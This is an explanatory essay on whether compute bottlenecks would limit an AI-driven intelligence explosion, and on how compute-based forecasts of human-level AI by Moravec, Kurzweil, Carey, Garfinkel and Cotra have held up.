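All these estimates use data from years in which compute was growing, which can make r too high. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's 2025 report, illustrates the problem with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The company would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model with its 2025 methods, so it reports that its methods have improved 3.3-fold (10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25).

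Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 model was larger. To exclude that part, the company can run the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations. The resulting model matches what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain would have been only 2.5-fold if compute had stopped growing in 2025.

Davidson thinks the correction is small and that scale-dependent methods are probably not a serious obstacle to an explosion. The bias arises when compute grows between a method's invention and the measurement of its benefit. He guesses that AI companies compare each model with a recent one, which leaves little time for compute to grow. A company would exaggerate the gain from mixture-of-experts models far more if it invented them when training runs used 10^22 operations but measured the gain only when runs used 10^25.

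The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 matters because r is close to the threshold of 1. If research effort tripled during the year, a 3.3-fold gain gives an r of 1.10 and a 2.5-fold gain gives 0.83. In the simplest model, the first value leads to an explosion and the second to a slowdown. A modest correction can therefore reverse the forecast when the best estimates are so close to 1. Davidson's figures are invented, so this example doesn't show that the real r is below 1.

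His argument is also stronger for companies' internal measurements than for public ones. The published r for language models relies on work by Ho and colleagues that covers more than a decade, and growth in compute could have inflated the gains a good deal over that time. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures for both calculations, which would cost them little because they would only need to train a smaller version of a new model.

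Running new methods at the old scale shows how much they would have helped if compute had stayed fixed, but not whether anyone would have found them under that constraint.

### Methods that need larger machines

Anson Ho considered the same problem for Epoch AI and was more sceptical. He thought methods were probably improving about tenfold a year rather than threefold, which on its own would roughly double r. But existing models of the loop leave out the possibility that larger training runs produced much of the measured progress, and he thought they therefore overstated what researchers contribute. On balance, he guessed that compute bottlenecks would be strong and that an explosion was less likely than he had thought before.

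To get around the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to find many improvements that help at any scale, or a few that help enormously at the present one. Ho suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. He makes an exception for better data, which might bring fast progress without larger runs. He also puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in methods within a year at about 15%.

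Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the bottleneck. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on the product of efficiency A and training compute T, so that a doubling of either is equally good:

C = A × T

They compare this with a formula in which a method is useful only up to the amount of compute available to exploit it:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10. As methods improve from 2 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 100. If methods then improve to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because min(A, T) is still 10. Researchers could keep making real discoveries, but these wouldn't lead to better models until there was more compute. If T then doubled to 20, capability would jump to 400. In this case, unused methods would accumulate during a pause in compute growth, and progress could be very rapid when the pause ended.

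The second formula illustrates how methods could keep improving on paper while AI systems did not improve. Nobody thinks the formula is exactly right, though, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show only that some important methods help more at larger scale.

The same paper also offers an answer to Ho's question of why nobody has found methods that greatly improve results on fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects five times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will be useful then. It has little reason to look for methods that need a thousand times more compute than anyone has, and it couldn't test them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for ways to get more from small runs, as many academic groups already do. Progress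 might then continue in a different direction.

The NanoGPT contest is some evidence that methods would keep improving if compute stopped growing, because every entry runs on the same eight processors. The 30-fold cut in training time equals a little over sixfold a year, which is faster than most estimates of progress in the field as a whole. But the contest's conditions favored fast progress, because the starting program was far from the best that people could already write, and contestants could borrow ideas from laboratories with much more compute. The gains were also measured on only one small model and one target.

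The effect of a freeze may also depend on when it happens, a complication Forethought raised in its notes on scale-dependent methods. Each increase in scale makes new methods worth finding and easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, but in a very small model the difference could be easy to miss. If compute stopped growing just after a large increase, researchers would have many unexplored methods to try. If it had stayed at the same level for ten years, they would probably have found most of the good ones. We therefore can't assume that the past rate of progress at a fixed scale would hold at a larger scale in the future.

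This matters for proposals to limit AI by limiting compute. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. The agreement would also restrict research, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall to a third each year. At that rate, it would take a little over four years before a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be trained under the cap. At the slower rate Forethought calculated for a constant scale, with efficiency doubling every 13 months, it would take about seven. Even the slower rate depends on the one-time switch to Transformers, so a cap might last longer than its supporters fear. But it would also give developers a strong reason to look for methods that work well just below it.

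### Getting more from the same compute

If compute were fixed, researchers could still make progress by wasting less of it. They run many experiments that teach them little, and someone with better judgement could learn as much from fewer. The scenario AI 2027, quoted in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, predicted that limited hardware would sharply slow research unless AI became better at choosing experiments. The scenario therefore treated it as important to forecast when AI would choose them better than any person.

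Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark's comparison of AI models with human researchers, which Anthropic published in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

That percentage doesn't measure how much compute better decisions would save. Suppose better decisions let a laboratory learn twice as much from the same experiments, as if its research compute had doubled. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months, so the gain would make up for roughly seven months without growth. Judgement would have to keep improving to make up for a long freeze, and the savings are limited because avoiding every useless experiment can save only the compute those experiments now use.

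It is also unclear whether good judgement would be enough to recognise an idea that looks poor in small models and helps only in very large ones. If it isn't, someone would still have to pay for a large run to test the idea.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, finds new algorithms through search instead of judgement. A user supplies a program and a way to score it automatically. Google's Gemini models generate changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The search can test a huge number of versions, so it turns compute into new algorithms fairly directly.

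AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

In that last result, a Gemini model helped to shorten Gemini's own training. But it would take about 70 savings of 1% to halve the training time, whereas the published estimates suggest that methods as a whole achieve at least one such halving a year. AlphaEvolve also works only when a computer can score each version quickly and with little compute. A multiplication routine can be scored this way, but a new design for a large model may need several weeks of training before anyone knows whether it is better. Nobody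 could do thousands of training runs that long, especially with a fixed supply of chips.

Improvements of this kind can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can be made at most twice as fast. Similarly, if search removed every inefficiency in one half of the training process but couldn't improve the other, the total cost would fall by at most half. They therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", with rapid progress on the parts of the work that are easy to check, followed by a wait for progress on the rest.

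They also report an experiment in which METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT contest and measured how much the speed improved as the agents spent more on compute. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. People had continued to find improvements at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The comparison is rough, because the agents' results come from a single run and the human cost comes from interviews with contestants. But if agents stall that early on a problem this small and easy to score, running more copies of them would be a poor substitute for growth in compute, and the agents themselves would have to improve.

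## How forecasts based on computing power have turned out

Since the 1970s, people have used trends in computing power to predict when machines would match human intelligence, and some of those dates can now be checked. Each forecast combines a prediction about hardware with an assumption about methods. One can be right while the other is wrong, so it makes sense to score them separately.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

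In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. He gave no separate date for methods because he thought they would follow the hardware.

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay critical of such forecasts, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008, but that seems too late. Moravec wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that the fastest experimental supercomputers could already perform a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions a second. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 in 2002. Human-level AI did not follow in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

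Moravec counted the operations a brain needs to run, but not those a machine needs to learn. The omission was natural in 1988, when people usually wrote a chess program by hand and then ran it. Even in 2007, researchers had no standard way to get better results from much more computing power. Yudkowsky gives the example of that year's winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry averaged the predictions of 107 models, because making a single neural network larger helped very little at the time.

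Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also rose. In 2004 he recalled that his first rough figure was 10^12 operations a second. By 1998 it was 10^14, because he estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (10^9 instructions a second) and that the brain is 100,000 times as large. If computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase in the requirement moves the predicted date back by about 13 years.

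In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s, and he was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second at ordinary precision and up to eight times as many at the low precision that is good enough for many neural networks.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec this time expected human-level ability to arrive later than the hardware for it, with robots starting to rival human intelligence by 2050. It is too early to check that forecast, but he had no trend in the progress of methods from which to calculate the extra decades. He also expected intelligence to develop through robots that first mastered the physical world, whereas AI has so far advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in robotics.

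In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. By 2001 he had moved that date to 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used a lower estimate of 10^16 operations a second. Both books gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI.

His hardware prediction was too optimistic. At the RTX 4090's price, $1,000 bought between 5 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^14 operations a second, depending on precision. He had predicted 50 to 400 times as much for 2023. At the 49% yearly gain in operations per dollar that Epoch AI measured, closing that gap would take another 10 to 15 years. His date for human-level AI has not yet arrived, and it no longer looks extreme, since AI agents can now finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

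Moravec expected robots to lead, and Kurzweil expected the software to come from research on the brain. Neither predicted that the most capable systems would come from training large networks on text.

### The debate over "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's May 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, an almost elevenfold increase each year. Some readers concluded that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that the trend could last.

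Carey pointed out that the compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in these projects, so most of the growth came from spending. He thought even companies as large as Google and Amazon could sustain that growth for at most about two and a half more years. He then asked which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. One was the computation a human brain performs in 18 years. Another was the computation it performs in 300 years, roughly how long a person would need to play as many games of Go as the program AlphaGo Zero played in training. A third was the computation needed to simulate the evolution of the brain, which he considered out of reach.

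Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose capability is compute multiplied by the quality of methods. If we know how capable AI systems are, and then learn that they used far more compute than we thought, their methods must be worse than we thought. Further progress will therefore need more compute than we expected, just as growth in compute is about to slow. One reply was that capability is hard to measure, so the discovery might instead mean people had underestimated how capable the systems were.

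The 3.5-month trend ended even sooner than Carey expected. GPT-3, in 2020, used about twice as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017. If the trend had continued, the largest training run would have grown more than 400-fold in that time.

But growth then continued at a slower rate for much longer than he expected. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train leading models rose about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, or an average of 5.3-fold a year. Training compute was still growing about fivefold a year in 2026. If we use Kurzweil's later figure of 10^16 operations a second for the brain, Carey's 18-year milestone is about 6 × 10^24 operations and his 300-year milestone is just under 10^26. The largest training runs have probably passed both.

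Garfinkel's reasoning was sound, but his conclusion depended on growth in computing power ending soon. That growth continued because companies raised their spending by more than he and Carey thought likely. His argument will apply whenever spending levels off.

Forecasts of a slowdown can fail too. In 2023 Constantin considered a scenario in which slow memory would limit the growth of training compute to threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and summarized it as "GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Its training run was probably not the company's largest, but other runs had already exceeded the threefold growth that the scenario allowed by 2030. Constantin had presented the scenario as one possibility and discussed ways around the memory problem.

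### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She defined its subject, "transformative AI", in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

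Cotra calculated when somebody could afford to train such a system. She estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how much compute the largest project could buy each year. To estimate the requirement, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a formula that we can write as

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

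F is the number of operations the system performs for each second of its experience. H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether an action worked. K × P^α is the number of these horizons needed to train a network with P parameters, where K and α are constants from scaling laws. She set F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

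H was her largest source of uncertainty, because she thought it could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. A network that predicts the next word can learn from each word, but someone who plans a research project may wait years to find out whether the plan was good. Changing H from a second to a year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million.

She considered six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes them as different answers to the question of how much compute "trained" the human brain. For each anchor, she also estimated how fast better methods would reduce the compute required, and she capped the total reduction by 2100.

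| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for methods to halve it | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
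| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H of weeks to years | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The requirements span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra combined them into a single probability distribution and gave the three brain-sized networks the most weight.

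She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy, after which it would grow with that economy, at about 3% a year. She expected a dollar to buy 10^17 operations in 2020 and that number to double every two and a half years. On these assumptions, the largest project of 2025 could afford 4 × 10^26 operations. That was a good prediction, since the largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations.

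Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Ajeya Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### How better methods change the date

Cotra based her assumption about how fast methods would improve mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing power needed to get the same result halved every 16 months. A colleague's summary of Grace's survey gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose longer halving times because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, but nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of the forecast.

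The medium-horizon anchor is a good example of how much this matters. The gap between the 3 × 10^34 operations needed with 2020 methods and the 4 × 10^26 affordable in 2025 is about 26.2 doublings. Each year after 2025, higher spending closes half a doubling and cheaper compute closes another 0.4. If methods halve the requirement m times a year from 2020 onwards, the gap closes n years after 2025, where

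26.2 = 0.9n + m(n + 5)

With a halving every two years, m is 0.5 and n is about 17, so the date is 2042. Other rates give very different dates:

| How fast methods cut the requirement | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Half every 3 years | 2045 |
| Half every 2 years | 2042 |
| Half every year | 2036 |
| To a third every year | 2032 |
| To a tenth every year | 2027 |

These dates ignore Cotra's limits on spending and on the total reduction. The limit on the reduction matters as much as the rate. For this anchor, she assumed that better methods could cut the requirement by at most 1,000-fold, so it could never fall below 3 × 10^31 operations. On her spending assumptions, nobody could afford that many until about 2043, however quickly methods improved. Methods that cut the requirement to a third each year from 2020 would have reached the 1,000-fold limit by 2026. Updating only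 the rate therefore gives a date that is still too late.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the forecast's apparent error to its assumption about how fast methods would improve. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast. Both versions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. By Crox's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because compute grew 3.6-fold and methods improved threefold. Cotra had expected methods to improve only about 1.3-fold a year. Putting the new figures into Davidson's version gives a date of about 2030.

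Critics had noticed the weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that little research supported Cotra's figures for how fast methods would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values for such rates instead of ranges, which made the forecast too confident.

The retrospective evaluates Cotra's date mostly against newer forecasts, though. The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so transformative AI has not arrived, and nothing has yet refuted her median of 2052. AI progress since 2020 makes an earlier date more likely, but so far we can fully test only her inputs.

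How far AI has come on Cotra's scale is unclear, because it depends on how fast methods have improved. If they have improved threefold a year since 2020, a training run of 10^26 operations is now equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020 methods, less than a hundredth of the short-horizon requirement. If they have improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same run is equivalent to 10^32 operations, ten times the requirement. The tenfold rate would suggest that the short-horizon anchor is too low, but the threefold rate would leave it untested.

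Cotra did better than Moravec or Kurzweil at predicting which methods would succeed. Most of her forecast assumed that developers would scale up the neural networks of 2020. Her example of useful short-horizon training was a customer service system. Developers would train a language model on internet text, then on call transcripts, and finally with rewards based on people's ratings. OpenAI made ChatGPT in a similar way two years later. However, each step already existed in 2020, and she was predicting over a much shorter period than Moravec was in 1988.

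### Does the forecast give a date or a limit?

Yudkowsky thought that better numbers could not make this kind of forecast reliable. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. We can graph only the first. The compute needed will fall as knowledge grows, and at some point the rising supply will meet it, but we cannot tell when from the hardware curve.

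He also argued that comparing AI's use of computation with the brain's makes no more sense than comparing their use of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain may need far more computation or far less.

Cotra's forecast allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute needed for a given result would halve at a regular rate. Yudkowsky thought this treated better methods as more efficient versions of the same approach, whereas he expected researchers to switch to different approaches. As a check, he applied her halving time to the past. It implies that the methods of 2017, before the Transformer, could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute GPT-2 used.

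Later experiments suggest that he was right about this. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that an LSTM would need roughly 1,700 times as many operations to reach the same loss. This estimate is a long extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to match Cotra's rate.

Some of his own expectations have been less accurate. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Leading models have gone well past that level and are still large neural networks, though developers have changed how they train them. He also doubted that mixture-of-experts models would prove useful, but many developers now use them. These mistakes support his claim that it is hard to foresee which methods will work.

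Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the forecast was more useful for estimating the latest likely date than the exact one. If somebody could afford to train a transformative system by an expensive route in 2052, then somebody would probably have built one by that year, by that route or a cheaper one. Unknown methods could make the date earlier but not later. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because forecasters can estimate an upper limit without knowing which method will succeed.

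The limit holds only if the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, while Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would, given decades of further improvements. The success of larger models since then favours Karnofsky's view. Other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data or strict regulation, could still delay AI after the compute became affordable. For such reasons, Cotra treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected its probabilities to be too high for the 2020s and too low for the 2070s.

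An upper limit is also much less informative than a date. A median of 2052 is compatible with arrival in 2028 or 2048, and anyone preparing for it needs to know which.

Yudkowsky also noted that 2050 was exactly 30 years away when Cotra wrote. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit this rule only loosely. People who used Cotra's report also reached different conclusions. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and some others' were 15 years away or less.

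### Later revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that AI might only need to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. She therefore thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. She later gave a median in the early 2030s, but for a weaker milestone than transformative AI.

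Some newer forecasts have dropped the comparison with biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its makers use METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete to estimate the effective compute required, which ties the estimate to the performance of real systems. But forecasters still have to guess how long those tasks must be before AI can do the whole job. For AI that could seriously speed up its own development, guesses have ranged from a few weeks to a few months.

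### Why the record is weak evidence

Of the dates for human-level or transformative AI discussed here, only Moravec's 2010 has passed, and he was wrong. Kurzweil's 2029, Moravec's 2050 and Cotra's 2052 are still to come. Moravec's first hardware prediction came true years early and his second roughly on time, while Kurzweil's was at least a decade too optimistic and Cotra's was close.

These forecasts are not independent tests, because all three forecasters used the brain as a measure of the computing power needed for intelligence, and Kurzweil drew on Moravec's work. They also all wrote while computing power was growing quickly, so their record cannot show how well such forecasts would work if growth stopped.

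How accurate these forecasts seem also depends on the standard of comparison. Karnofsky, whose own median was about 2060, considered Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive for a prediction made decades ahead, because most people then ignored the possibility altogether. An error of 20 years is small by that standard, but very large for a company or government deciding what to do this decade.

If human-level AI arrived in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, the correct date could still be partly luck. He expected that by then $1,000 would buy more computing power than a brain has, and that brain research would supply the software. Instead, computing would have cost far more than he expected, companies would have made up the difference by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on single training runs, and the software would have come from networks trained on text.
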